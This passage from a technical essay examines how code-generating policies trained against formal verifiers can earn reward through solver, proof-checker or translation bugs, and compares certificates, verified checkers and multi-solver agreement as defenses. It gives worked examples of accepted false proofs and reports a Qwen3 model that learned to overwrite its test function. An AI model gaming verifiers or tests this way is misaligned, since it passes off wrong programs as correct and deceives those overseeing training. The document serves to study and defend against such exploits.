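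With certificates, a program earns the reward only if the verifier accepts it and a checker accepts the proof for every query. A program that passes the verifier because of a wrong unsat then earns nothing, unless the checker is also faulty. In the finite-field bug in cvc5, for example, the solver treated 2w₀ + w₁ as a sum of bits, although the query contained no equations that force w₀ and w₁ to be bits. A certificate would have to cite such equations to justify this step, so a checker with a correct rule for these sums would reject it.

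Certificates would not affect any of the exploits that researchers have observed in training against Dafny or Verus. In the Cowbell Packing task, result = 0 really does contradict result < 0, and a certificate for this takes only a few steps. Philipp claims that, with this system, an agent can't earn a passing verdict by exploiting "a solver or translation bug". The claim about the solver follows from the design if the checkers are correct, although nobody has trained a model with the system. The claim about translation is too broad, because Philipp's own examples of Verus front-end bugs lead to queries that really are unsatisfiable, which would pass both the certificate check and the check on the last stage of translation.

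The main drawback is that some correct programs lose their reward. In Verus's standard library, 95.9% of queries pass. If each query independently had that chance of passing, a program with ten queries would have about a 66% chance of passing them all. Holes probably cluster in certain programs, such as those with non-linear arithmetic, so most programs would do better than this and a few would almost never pass. A policy can still raise its average reward by writing shorter programs with fewer proof obligations.

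To see the effect on training, suppose the policy writes eight programs for one task. Four are correct and have complete certificates, two are correct but have a hole in the proof, and two are wrong. The table shows the advantage each program receives under the group-relative method described earlier.

| Program | Reward depends on the verifier alone | Reward also requires a complete certificate |
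|---|---|---|
| Correct, complete certificate | 0.58 | 1 |
| Correct, hole in the proof | 0.58 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1.73 | −1 |

Training would now discourage the style of the two correct programs whose proofs have holes as much as that of the wrong programs. This would move the policy towards programs that Z3 can certify. For instance, the policy might replace a product with repeated addition or avoid strings.

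This shift has an advantage, because strings and non-linear arithmetic are also where the OpFuzz campaign found most of Z3's soundness bugs. But some tasks require these features. The specification of Tan's Farm-area task multiplies two variables, so the policy can't avoid non-linear arithmetic. If Z3 could never certify the resulting proof, every attempt would earn zero reward, however good the program, and the policy would learn nothing from the task.

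One compromise is to give partial credit, say 0.5, when the verifier accepts a program but its certificate has a hole. This protects correct programs but can still reinforce solver exploits on hard tasks. If seven attempts fail and the eighth receives 0.5 through a solver bug, its advantage after dividing by the standard deviation is about 2.6, the same as with full reward. In methods that skip this division, partial credit would halve the advantage but still reinforce the exploit.

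Developers could instead leave uncertified programs out of the update. Training would then neither directly reinforce a possible exploit nor penalize a correct program for a hole in its proof. But the policy would learn nothing from those programs and could still drift towards writing more of them, because lowering the probability of failed programs raises the probability of all other outputs.

Queries without a complete certificate could also go to a different kind of check. Cao and colleagues do something similar by having a language model try to prove a condition in Lean when a solver can't settle it. Of the 81 proposals their system verified, 22 needed this step because the solvers had left them unresolved. In training, such a fallback could recover the reward for some correct programs with non-linear arithmetic, but it would take much longer than checking a certificate and would succeed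 only when the model found a proof.

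## How a wrong verdict can survive a proof check

If the checker is correct, an accepted certificate shows only that the formula the checker read has no solution. A wrong program can still earn the reward if the checker has a bug, the proof refutes a different formula from the verifier's query, the query misstates what the program does, or the specification describes the wrong behavior.

### False proofs that checkers accepted

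Philipp found errors in three existing checkers: drat-trim, its companion lrat-check, and lrat-trim. All three check proofs about formulas whose variables are only true or false. Such proofs matter for SMT solvers too, because Sundance's proof format extends the one drat-trim reads, and Philipp's method for bit-vectors ends in a proof of this kind. The SAT competitions, where solvers for such formulas compete, use drat-trim's format to validate their results (Heule, 2016, *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker*).

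Each checker accepted a proof that a satisfiable formula had no solution. The example for lrat-check has two clauses:

(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂)

Setting x₂ to true satisfies both clauses. The false proof has a single step, which adds the empty clause and gives no hints. A checker should follow a step's hints to a contradiction by unit propagation, and reject the step if it doesn't reach one. No hints could make this step valid, because each clause has two statements that could still be true, so unit propagation can't derive anything from it. lrat-check accepted the step anyway. It also accepted empty clauses whose hints led to no contradiction, and Philipp's comparison of checkers produced 229 cases of this pattern.

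The error in lrat-trim involves the formula (x₁ ∨ ¬x₁) ∧ ¬x₁, which is true when x₁ is false. The false proof works only if the first clause forces x₁ to be true, which would contradict the second clause, but the first clause is true whatever x₁ is.

drat-trim could misread numbers written with a leading zero. The input file refers to each variable by a number and uses a minus sign for "not". Philipp's example requires x₈ and ¬x₁₀ but writes the 10 as 010. drat-trim read 010 in base eight, where it equals 8, so it checked x₈ ∧ ¬x₈ instead and accepted the formula as contradictory.

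Someone had already reported the lrat-check error and proposed a fix. Philipp reported the errors in lrat-trim and drat-trim in November 2026. The lrat-trim maintainer confirmed that the last release had the error, though the development version already rejected the false proof. The drat-trim report was still unanswered three days later.

A policy trained with Verus would find these errors hard to exploit, because it writes neither the formula file nor the certificate. The drat-trim error needs a leading zero that ordinary tools are unlikely to write. The lrat-check error is more worrying, because a solver that wrongly reports "unsat" could end its proof with a step that the hints don't support. All three errors would matter more if the model submitted its own proofs.

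A wrong result can pass a proof check if the checker itself has a bug, as happened with Lean's kernel. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the bug came to light in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an apparent AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after that.

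### A valid proof of the wrong problem

Sundance returned a wrong unsat in the case described earlier because it kept the constraint x = 1 after the script had replaced it with x = 2. It also wrote a proof that x = 1 and x = 2 can't both hold. Philipp's verified LRAT checker correctly accepted the proof because every step was valid, but the proof's assumptions came from Sundance's version of the script, which still included x = 1.

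Scripts use commands to open and close scopes, and closing a scope removes the constraints added inside it. A verifier might check the two branches of `Max` in separate scopes, with a > b in one and a ≤ b in the other. A solver that merged the scopes would find a contradiction whatever the method's body did, and its proof of that contradiction could be correct.

To prevent this, the checker has to read the query itself. Philipp's SMT checkers do this, and they track for themselves when scopes open and close. In the Sundance script, they would find that only x = 2 is still asserted, so a proof that also needs x = 1 would fail the check.

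Solvers can misread a formula in other ways. SMT-LIB's `let` gives temporary names to several expressions at once. In this example, a is a variable that already exists outside the `let`:

let a = 5 and b = a in (b = 0)

Under the standard, b takes the value of the outer a, so setting the outer a to 0 satisfies the formula. The bit-vector solver Boolector instead bound b to the new a, read the formula as 5 = 0 and returned unsat. An older version of Bitwuzla, another bit-vector solver, had the same bug in a slightly more complicated case. A certificate for 5 ≠ 0 would be easy to write and correct, even though the original formula is satisfiable.

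Philipp's own system once had a related flaw. One program checked that a query matched Verus's intermediate code, and another checked the proof. An independent reviewer found that the two could parse a specially written name differently, so a false query passed both checks. The programs now split text into symbols by the same rules, and they agreed on two million randomly generated or altered inputs.

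A proof can also be about the right formula but prove less than its user assumes. The format that drat-trim checks allows a step to add a clause that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, provided that it can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Such a step is harmless in a proof of unsatisfiability, but it can remove solutions. For example, if a third variable x₃ can take either value, adding x₁ to the formula x₁ ∨ x₂ reduces the number of solutions from six to four. *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (2025) reports that another certification framework didn't account for this and could accept two formulas as equivalent when one had six solutions and the other four. The fix was a new drat-trim option that allows only clauses that follow from earlier ones.

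Steps of this kind are unsafe in SMT proofs. Suppose the query is x < 0, and the checker treats comparisons as Boolean variables with no arithmetic meaning. Then x > 0 is a new variable that no clause contradicts, so the rule lets the proof add it. The proof can then derive the empty clause from the valid arithmetic lemma that x < 0 and x > 0 can't both hold, even though x = −1 satisfies the query. Philipp's format therefore excludes these steps.

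### Queries that misstate the program

A front end can also produce a query that really has no solution but doesn't express whether the program is correct. Boogie, through which Dafny sends its queries, replaces each assignment with an assumption about a new version of the variable. Take this short program:

```
c := 0;
c := 1;
assert c == 5;
```

The assertion is false. A correct translation uses two versions of c and asks whether the assertion can fail:

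c₁ = 0 ∧ c₂ = 1 ∧ c₂ ≠ 5

This has a solution, so the verifier rejects the program. Now suppose that a bug made the front end use the same version twice:

c₁ = 0 ∧ c₁ = 1 ∧ c₁ ≠ 5

No number equals both 0 and 1, so unsat is the correct answer. Every correct checker would therefore accept the proof, and the false assertion would pass.

The three Verus bugs that Philipp reports have the same effect. Two of them let a program define a type in terms of itself in a way Verus should forbid. The third is the bit-shift error mentioned earlier. All three are in parts of Verus that run before the translation step Philipp checks.

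Other verifiers have had similar problems. *Sound State Encodings in Translational Separation Logic Verifiers (Extended Version)* (2026) traces eight reported soundness bugs to faulty translations in Prusti, VerCors and Nagini, which verify Rust, Java and Python programs respectively. In one, VerCors translated the integer types `int` and `short` to the same type. In another, Nagini failed to track changes to static fields, the variables that belong to a class as a whole.

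*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes how fuzzing led to fifty fixed bugs in Frama-C, but doesn't report how many of them could make a wrong program pass. It also mentions that several groups have fuzzed Dafny's verifier and compiler. Its author is not fully convinced that bugs in such tools are very dangerous in practice. That doubt is reasonable for programmers who want their code to work, since they would rarely write a wrong program that happens to trigger a bug. It is less reassuring for training, which reinforces any program that passes. A policy can also reach front-end bugs more directly than solver bugs, because the front end reads exactly what the policy writes.

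### Checking each translation

Proving a whole verifier correct is hard. Boogie, for example, has more than 30,000 lines of C#, and its developers change it often. Translation validation instead checks each run of the translator separately.

Parthasarathy, Müller and Summers (2021), in *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator (extended version)*, modified Boogie to write an Isabelle proof for each procedure it verifies. The proof shows that if the final verification condition is valid, the procedure can't violate its specification. It covers three main steps:

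1. Boogie removes loops and adds checks of their invariants.
2. It replaces assignments with assumptions about new versions of the variables.
3. It builds the verification condition.

For the second step, the proof must show that no assumption fixes a version that an earlier one has fixed. The faulty translation that used c₁ twice would fail this check.

Parthasarathy and colleagues produced proofs for 96 of 100 programs from Boogie's test suite. They had chosen programs that used only supported features or that they could easily rewrite to do so. In a separate set of ten programs implementing well-known algorithms, Isabelle took between 19 and 53 seconds to check each proof. The proofs did not cover some early steps, such as replacing procedure calls with their specifications. They also did not cover the solver's answer, which would need its own certificate.

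For Dafny, this still leaves the translation from Dafny to Boogie unchecked, and that translation takes 17,200 lines of code. *Towards Trustworthy Automated Program Verifiers* (Parthasarathy, Dardinier and colleagues, 2024) validates the corresponding step for Viper, the language that Prusti, VerCors and Nagini build on. Isabelle accepted the proofs for all 72 test files, taking 39 seconds on average and never more than about four minutes. The researchers had simplified some files by hand, and the supported part of Viper did not include loops. They designed the method to extend to translations such as Dafny's but did not test it on them.

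Validation time would be a problem for training. At 39 seconds each, validating 200,000 programs would take about 90 days on one laptop, compared with the 23 hours estimated earlier for certificates. A training setup could reduce the time by validating only the programs that the verifier accepts, or a random sample of them. Parthasarathy and colleagues expected users to validate a program only occasionally, for instance before releasing it.

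The alternative is to write a new translator and prove it correct once, so that individual runs need no new proof about the translation. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, 2025) presents a program that generates verification conditions for Dafny and is proved correct in the proof assistant HOL4. The program handles loops, arrays and methods that call each other, but it covers only a subset of the language and is separate from the Dafny verifier that Tan used.

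Philipp's check on the last stage of Verus's translation, described earlier, also validates each run. The validator passes the exact text it has accepted to the proof checkers, and an Isabelle proof connects that text to a formal definition of Verus's intermediate code.

Four of six independent reviews of that definition found errors, including unjustified axioms, although the validator had reported complete success before every review. The final theorem also guarantees nothing if the background axioms contradict one another, and Verus adds thousands of lines of these axioms to a query.

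### What verifying the checker adds

A verified checker comes with a machine-checked proof about its own code. For Philipp's fast LRAT checker, let b be the contents of the formula file. The theorem is:

if the checker accepts, then parse(b) is a formula f, and f is unsatisfiable.

This rules out the kinds of error found in the three older checkers. An accepted proof can't end in an unsupported empty clause or rely on a clause that forces nothing. The theorem also covers how the checker reads the file, so misreading 010 as 8 would violate it.

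Hints make it practical to prove a checker correct. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced LRAT, a proof format with hints, because a checker that doesn't have to search can be simple enough to verify, and it presents checkers verified in two proof assistants. An unverified program usually adds the hints. It might turn an incorrect proof into a valid one, but this does no harm if the verified checker reads the original formula and accepts only valid steps.

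Verifying a checker reduces the number of components that users must trust, but some remain. Philipp's checkers still depend on the proof kernel, compilers and Verus front end mentioned earlier. Users of cake_lpr, another LRAT checker, don't have to trust a compiler, because its guarantee extends to the machine code. Philipp's fast checker was about eight times faster than cake_lpr on the proofs used to compare them.

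The programs that read SMT queries are also unverified. Philipp had two of them compared with each other, but the one for bit-vectors and floating-point numbers has no counterpart to compare it with. A reviewer deliberately put 18 errors into it, and the AI agents' original tests missed 15. Three of these could have led to a false acceptance, including one that swapped "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". After the agents added 101 tests, the expanded set caught all 18.

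The theorem also depends on the definitions it uses. Philipp's agents took some of these from the SMT-LIB standard and found a misplaced parenthesis in one. Another, taken literally, gave different results from Z3 on 12,867 inputs, so the agents had to decide what the standard meant. The theorem requires accepted formulas to be unsatisfiable, but it doesn't require the checker to accept valid proofs. A checker that rejected everything would satisfy the theorem, and a policy trained with that checker would never earn a reward.

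A correct checker also doesn't establish that a program's specification describes the intended task, so the Cowbell program that always returns 0 would still pass. The surrounding software can fail too. When Philipp deliberately inserted defects to test the system, the verified checkers rejected every false proof, but the tools enforcing the development process had six gaps.

### How much smaller the target is

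The usual reply to these objections is that even an imperfect checker has far fewer places where errors can go unnoticed than a solver does, and the code sizes support this. The line counts in the table come from Philipp, Shah and colleagues and from the two validation projects, which did not all count lines the same way.

| Component | Lines of code |
|---|---|
| Z3 | 519,367 |
| cvc5 | 358,294 |
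| Boogie | over 30,000 |
| Dafny's translation to Boogie | 17,200 |
| Sundance | 13,612 |
| Code and definitions to trust in Philipp's SMT checkers | about 5,200 |

A small checker can still have serious bugs, as the errors in drat-trim, lrat-check and lrat-trim show. The OpFuzz campaign found 157 soundness bugs in Z3, or about 0.3 per thousand lines at Z3's present size. At that rate, a 5,200-line checker would contain one or two. This estimate is rough because Z3 has changed since the campaign and the 157 bugs include wrong sat answers.

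The verified checkers have a better record so far. Philipp ran the two LRAT checkers on 14,555 test cases, and neither accepted any of the about 3,200 cases it should reject. But the checkers are new and have had far less outside scrutiny than Z3.

A checker also makes a solver bug harder for a policy to exploit. The policy needs a program that triggers the bug and leads the solver to write a bad proof that the checker accepts, whereas without a checker, triggering the bug is enough. If a program triggered a solver bug once in a million attempts and the checker accepted one in a thousand of the resulting bad proofs, a false acceptance would occur once in a billion attempts. Training couldn't reach this exploit gradually, because triggering the solver bug alone would earn no reward.

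Checking the solver's proof does not protect against bugs in the front end, which translates the program into the solver's input. Dafny's translation and Boogie together have more than 47,000 lines of code, about nine times as many as a reader has to trust in Philipp's SMT checkers. A single bug in this front end can let a wrong verdict pass the proof check. Once a training setup checks certificates, its developers would probably gain more from validating the translation than from making the checker smaller.

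## Cross-checking several solvers

A training setup can send each query to a second solver and compare the answers, instead of asking for a proof. This can make false acceptance much rarer or slightly more common, depending on the rule for combining the answers.

### Requiring agreement or taking the first answer

Under an agreement rule, a query passes only if every solver returns unsat. Under a first-answer rule, the setup runs the solvers in parallel and takes the first definite answer. *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026) calls a tool that combines several solvers on the same input a portfolio solver, and generally allows such tools only in the competition's parallel track. A first-answer portfolio solves more problems than any of its members, which is appealing in training because a correct program loses its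 reward when the solver times out. But a bug in any one member is then enough to cause a false acceptance.

Only Z3 proved "false" in the Frama-C report described earlier, so a rule that accepts the first answer would have accepted Z3's result, while a rule that requires solvers to agree would have rejected it.

Suppose each solver wrongly returns unsat for 1 in 10,000 wrong programs. The table shows how often a wrong program would pass under each rule.

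| Rule | If errors are independent | If all the solvers share a tenth of their errors |
|---|---|---|
| One solver | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two solvers, both must return unsat | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Two solvers, either unsat is enough | about 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 5,300 |
| Three solvers, two must return unsat | about 1 in 33 million | about 1 in 100,000 |

If two solvers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 100 million. That rises to about 1 in 100,000 if a tenth of each solver's errors also occur in the other. Adding more solvers doesn't help against an error that all of them share.

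The figure of 1 in 5,000 assumes that the correct solver doesn't return sat before the faulty one returns unsat. This is realistic for program verification, because queries from Dafny and Verus contain many "for all" statements, and solvers can rarely show that such a formula has a solution. The correct solver would usually return unknown or time out, leaving the wrong unsat as the only definite answer.

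### Why errors coincide

Two solvers that share no bug can still fail together more often than their overall error rates would suggest. Suppose that 1% of wrong programs use non-linear arithmetic, that each solver independently errs on 1 in 100 of those, and that neither errs on anything else. Each solver's overall error rate is then 1 in 10,000, so if their errors were independent across all wrong programs, both would be wrong on one in 100 million. But both are actually wrong on 1% × 1/100 × 1/100 of the programs, or one in a million, which is a hundred times as many. Non-linear arithmetic was in fact a weak spot in both Z3 and CVC4.

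If the policy came to write only programs with non-linear arithmetic, the joint error rate in this example would rise from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000. An error rate like this holds only for a particular set of programs, and training changes which programs the policy writes. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, similarly distinguishes measuring a verifier's errors on a fixed set from measuring them under a search for inputs that it misjudges.

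If a program is rewarded only when both solvers accept it, training can't reinforce an exploit that works only on Z3. This protects against most solver bugs, but training can still reinforce exploits that work on both solvers. Suppose that one such exploit appears in one of every ten million programs. A run with 200,000 programs would have about a 2% chance of producing it. If it did appear, and worked on many tasks that the policy couldn't solve honestly, training could make it common. The joint error rate from before training would then be a poor estimate of the trained policy's joint error rate.

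### Evidence of shared errors

The `let` bug described earlier affected both Boolector 3.2.4 and Bitwuzla 0.9.1. Philipp's example for Bitwuzla has one `let` inside another. If Boolector also mishandled that formula, both solvers would have returned the same wrong unsat.

Aina Niemetz and Mathias Preiner co-wrote the main papers on both solvers, and Bitwuzla is Boolector's successor. Philipp doesn't trace how the bug arose in each, but the case shows why two different solvers may not be independent checks. Version 0.10.0 of Bitwuzla fixed the bug. Boolector's developers have archived its code, so a setup that still uses it will keep the bug.

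Solvers from different teams can share code too. SMT-COMP, the yearly solver competition, accepts "derived" solvers, which extend another team's solver, and "wrapper" tools, which call other solvers for parts of a problem. Its rules require both to name the solvers they use, which would help a developer avoid pairing a solver with one derived from it. Shah and colleagues ran one version of Sundance with Z3's arithmetic module instead of its own. A bug in that module could have caused wrong answers in both Z3 and this version of Sundance. Sundance's normal configuration is better for cross-checking Z3 because it has its own arithmetic code and does little preprocessing, although its arithmetic still follows published methods and existing implementations.

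Separate development doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a system compares the results. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written this way fail independently. Philipp cites their experiment as evidence that agents who work separately can still make related errors.

That point applies to Philipp's own pairs of checkers, because nearly all the agents that wrote them used the same model. The agents that wrote the Verus versions also read the Isabelle theories that those versions mirror. Philipp argues that checking the proofs with different tools limits shared errors in them, but that nothing similar limits shared errors in specifications, parsers and reviews. Using a different model family for one checker in each pair would reduce the risk.

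Two checkers can accept the same false proof even when their bugs are unrelated, as Lean's kernel and an older version of nanoda once did. This is the closest known parallel to a policy that defeats two checkers at once, though nobody has shown that the AI model involved was trying to do that.

Fuzzing campaigns provide less evidence than their totals suggest about how often solvers make the same error. Winterer and colleagues found wrong unsats by comparing Z3 with CVC4. Requiring the two solvers to agree would have blocked those answers, but the comparison can't detect errors that both solvers make, so the absence of such errors from the results isn't evidence that they are rare. STORM and Diver could detect joint errors, but their published totals count bugs separately for each solver and don't show how often two solvers were wrong on the same formula.

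### What competition results show

Competition results contain few wrong answers. In SMT-COMP's *Equality_NonLinearArith (Single Query Track)* (2025), cvc5 solved 6,722 of 10,232 problems and iProver solved 4,511, both with an error score of zero. cvc5, YicesQS and Bitwuzla also had error scores of zero in SMT-COMP's *BV (Single Query Track)* (2025), which covers bit-vectors with quantifiers.

These zeros are some evidence that the solvers are sound on ordinary problems, but little evidence that they resist exploits. The competition uses formulas from the public SMT-LIB collection, which rarely triggered bugs in the fuzzing campaigns until a tool altered them. The competition would also miss an error if every solver gave the same wrong answer to a problem whose status nobody knew.

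Disagreements between solvers are more visible in a neighbouring field, at CHC-COMP, a competition for tools that solve constrained Horn clauses. These are logical rules that can describe what a program's loops must preserve. The nine solvers in the 2026 competition did not seem to agree on around 20 tasks (CHC-COMP, 2026). After the 2025 competition, one researcher had to work out the right answers to disputed problems, and the organisers asked participants to review his corrections. The organisers had not yet decided how to treat tools that gave wrong results. Resolving disagreements is harder in a training run, where there can be thousands, too many to examine by hand.

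### The cost in lost rewards

An agreement rule can accept only what the weakest solver can prove. The table extends the earlier comparison by Shah and colleagues to more projects and to Alt-Ergo. It again shows the percentage of queries that each solver answered with unsat within 60 seconds. The projects DICE\* and vWasm are written in F\*.

| Solver | Verus, older projects | Verus, newer projects | Dafny | DICE\* | vWasm |
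|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 98.8 |
| cvc5 | 88.4 | 95.3 | 69.8 | 9.0 | 96.4 |
| Sundance | 83.0 | 90.2 | 73.7 | 25.6 | 84.8 |
| Alt-Ergo | 79.8 | 82.8 | 70.4 | 22.7 | 92.5 |

SMTInterpol, another solver that supports the features Verus needs, solved only 17.7% of the older Verus queries and 14.2% of the newer ones. cvc5 and Sundance were also producing proofs during these tests, so cvc5 might do better as a cross-check that doesn't require proofs. The table leaves out bit-vectors, non-linear arithmetic and strings, so it doesn't show how often the solvers would agree on those.

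As with certificates, the loss of correct programs grows with the number of queries per program. With five independent queries, about 79% of correct programs would pass at cvc5's rate for the newer Verus projects, but only about 17% at its rate for Dafny. The real loss would probably be smaller, because hard queries tend to cluster. DICE\*, where cvc5 did worst, has a median query size of 14 megabytes.

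Some of the gap comes from the test's bias towards Z3, noted earlier. Verifier developers have also tuned their translations and solver options to Z3. cvc5 performs worse on these queries with its default settings. Shah and colleagues used two options that cvc5's developers recommend, one of which makes it follow the verifier's triggers strictly. During training, the solvers should agree more often as the policy learns which programs both can prove.

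The extra computing time is manageable because the second solver needs to run only on programs that Z3 has accepted. Suppose there are 100,000 of these with one query each, and cvc5 uses the full minute on 30% of them. Those timeouts take 500 hours of solver time, or a little over three hours with 150 queries running at once, as on the machine Shah and colleagues used. A shorter limit would save time and lose relatively few proofs, since cvc5 had already proved 90.5% of the newer Verus queries after ten seconds.

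A second solver cannot check queries that use functions specific to the first. In other cases, the query must be translated before the second solver can read it. Shah and colleagues had to convert the queries to Alt-Ergo's own dialect, and an error in such a conversion could make the second solver solve a different problem. Developers could instead compare two versions of the same solver, as Sun and colleagues did in their fuzzing, but the versions would share most of their code and probably most of their bugs.

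### Every reward, a sample, or a held-out solver

Requiring two solvers to agree before giving any reward offers the most protection during training, because an exploit that works on only one solver is never rewarded. However, it also exposes both solvers to the policy, so if the policy learns to exploit an error they share, evaluation with the same pair will not catch it.

Auditing a sample takes less compute than checking every accepted program. If the setup sends 1% of 100,000 accepted programs to a second solver, and one accepted program in 1,000 exploits a solver bug, the audit has about a 63% chance of including at least one exploit. Noticing the exploit is harder because, with Dafny, cvc5 might fail to confirm about 30% of good programs, and an exploit would usually look like another of these failures.

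The overall share of unconfirmed programs is more informative than any single case. If exploits grew to 10% of accepted programs, the unconfirmed share would rise from 30% to about 37%. Random variation in a sample of 1,000 is about 1.4 percentage points, so developers would notice that rise but would miss an exploit in one program in 1,000. The share could also rise for a harmless reason, such as a shift towards programs that are harder for cvc5 to verify. To find the cause, developers would have to run the programs on test cases or look for repeated assertions.

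Developers can hold out one solver, using it only to measure progress and never to compute rewards. Training then does not directly favour programs that fool the held-out solver, so that solver errs on an exploit only if it happens to share the bug. For example, developers could use Z3 and Sundance for rewards and keep cvc5 for evaluation. If the pass rate under the training solvers kept rising while the rate under cvc5 levelled off, they would have a reason to investigate. Helff and colleagues saw a similar gap open between their original check and the check with renamed trains.

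A held-out solver can detect an exploit but doesn't stop training from reinforcing it. It also stays held out only if developers keep its answers from influencing the policy. If developers use those answers to choose between training runs or to select programs for the next training round, they begin to favour policies that pass both sets of solvers. This pressure is much weaker than a direct reward, but over many rounds it could have the same effect.

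### When the second solver doesn't agree

Whoever designs the setup must decide how to treat a program that Z3 accepts and the second solver doesn't confirm. They could give the program no reward, give it a negative reward, or leave it out of the update. Suppose a group of eight has three confirmed programs, two unconfirmed ones and three that Z3 rejected. The table shows the advantages under the group-relative method described earlier.

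| Program | No reward | Reward of −1 | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by both solvers | 1.29 | 1.12 | 1 |
| Accepted by Z3 but unconfirmed | −0.77 | −1.44 | none |
| Rejected by Z3 | −0.77 | −0.16 | −1 |

A negative reward pushes the policy hardest away from unconfirmed programs, whether they are exploits or correct programs that were too hard for the second solver. It also weakens the signal against ordinary failures. On a difficult task where seven programs fail and the eighth is correct but unconfirmed, a reward of −1 gives the only correct program an advantage of about −2.6. If that program instead gets no reward or is discarded, the policy learns nothing from the group.

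An experiment in *Steering RL Training* bears on this choice. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained to solve programming problems, but it could also earn the reward by replacing the function that ran the tests. It tried this in 0.09% of its answers before training, and exploited the flaw in about 79% after training without safeguards. The researchers then added monitors to flag suspected exploits. For each flagged answer, they either subtracted a penalty from the reward or used what they call screening, which removes the answer from the update.

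With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced exploitation to about zero and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Screening was slightly weaker because the monitor didn't flag some answers that replaced the test function but also solved the problem correctly. Rewarding these answers preserved the habit of replacing the function. Across all monitors, including imperfect ones, exploitation ended above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. However, screening did slightly less damage to the model's programming ability than the penalty did, with a difference of 2.3 percentage points.

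The penalty was as large as the reward for a correct answer, so it roughly cancelled the reward from an exploit. The results support giving an answer no reward over discarding it, but they don't test the stronger penalty of −1. Each setup also had only about three runs. The comparison with solvers is loose because the exploit worked on every problem, unlike most solver bugs.

Two failures in the experiment would be relevant to cross-checking. In one run, the monitor removed more than half of the answers, so the few exploits that it missed dominated what remained. A second solver that often times out could shrink the updates in the same way. In another run, the penalty was too small to offset the exploits that escaped detection. On a task where nothing else earns a reward, let d be the share of exploits that the check catches and −c the reward for a caught exploit. The average reward for an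 exploit is then

(1 − d) − dc,

which is negative only if c is greater than (1 − d)/d. If the check catches 90% of exploits, c must exceed about 0.11. If it examines a random 1% of accepted programs, c must exceed 99, even if it recognises every exploit it examines. Such a penalty would be ruinous for a correct program that the second solver failed to prove, so sampled audits are better suited to finding exploits than to punishing them.

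The response should also depend on the type of disagreement. If the second solver returns sat with values that make the formula true, Z3's unsat result was wrong, and developers can safely withhold the reward and save the query as a bug report. An unknown or a timeout is much weaker evidence of a bug. Discarding programs with those results avoids penalising the policy for correct programs, while still preventing it from earning a reward for a bug that only Z3 has.

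### Agreement compared with certificates

Both methods reduce reliance on Z3 but fail in different ways. The figures in the table come from Shah and colleagues and from Philipp, and they cover different sets of queries, so they are only a rough guide.

| | Agreement with a second solver | Checked certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage for Verus | cvc5 proved 95.3% of queries from newer projects | checkers certified 95.9% of the standard library's proof obligations |
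| Coverage for Dafny | cvc5 proved 69.8% of queries | Z3 proved 66.5% of queries with proofs turned on, before any check |
| Main cost | up to the full time limit for each query the second solver can't settle | changes to the solver, and checks that took about five times as long as verification for most code |
| Fails if | both solvers make an error on the same query | the checker has a bug or reads the wrong query |
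| Detects front-end bugs | no | no |

Requiring solvers to agree is easier to set up than checking certificates because it works with existing solvers, but it doesn't guarantee a correct result for any particular program. Z3 and cvc5 have about 878,000 lines of code between them, and neither has a small component that can confirm the result on its own. With a certificate, we no longer have to assume that two large programs won't fail together, only that a much smaller checker is correct.

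Competitions for solvers that handle only true-or-false variables already require certificates. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that a solver must log a proof of each unsat result, and that a problem counts as unsolved if the proof checker runs out of time. The competition also disqualifies any solver that reports unsat for a problem known to have a solution. One of SMT-COMP's five tracks checks the values that solvers return with sat, but none is for proofs.

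A training setup could use certificates where available and require solvers to agree on the remaining queries. If certificates covered a policy's programs as well as they cover Verus's standard library, only about 4% of queries would depend on agreement. That 4% would include much of the non-linear arithmetic, where solvers are more likely to fail together, so developers would have to watch whether the share of such queries grew during training.
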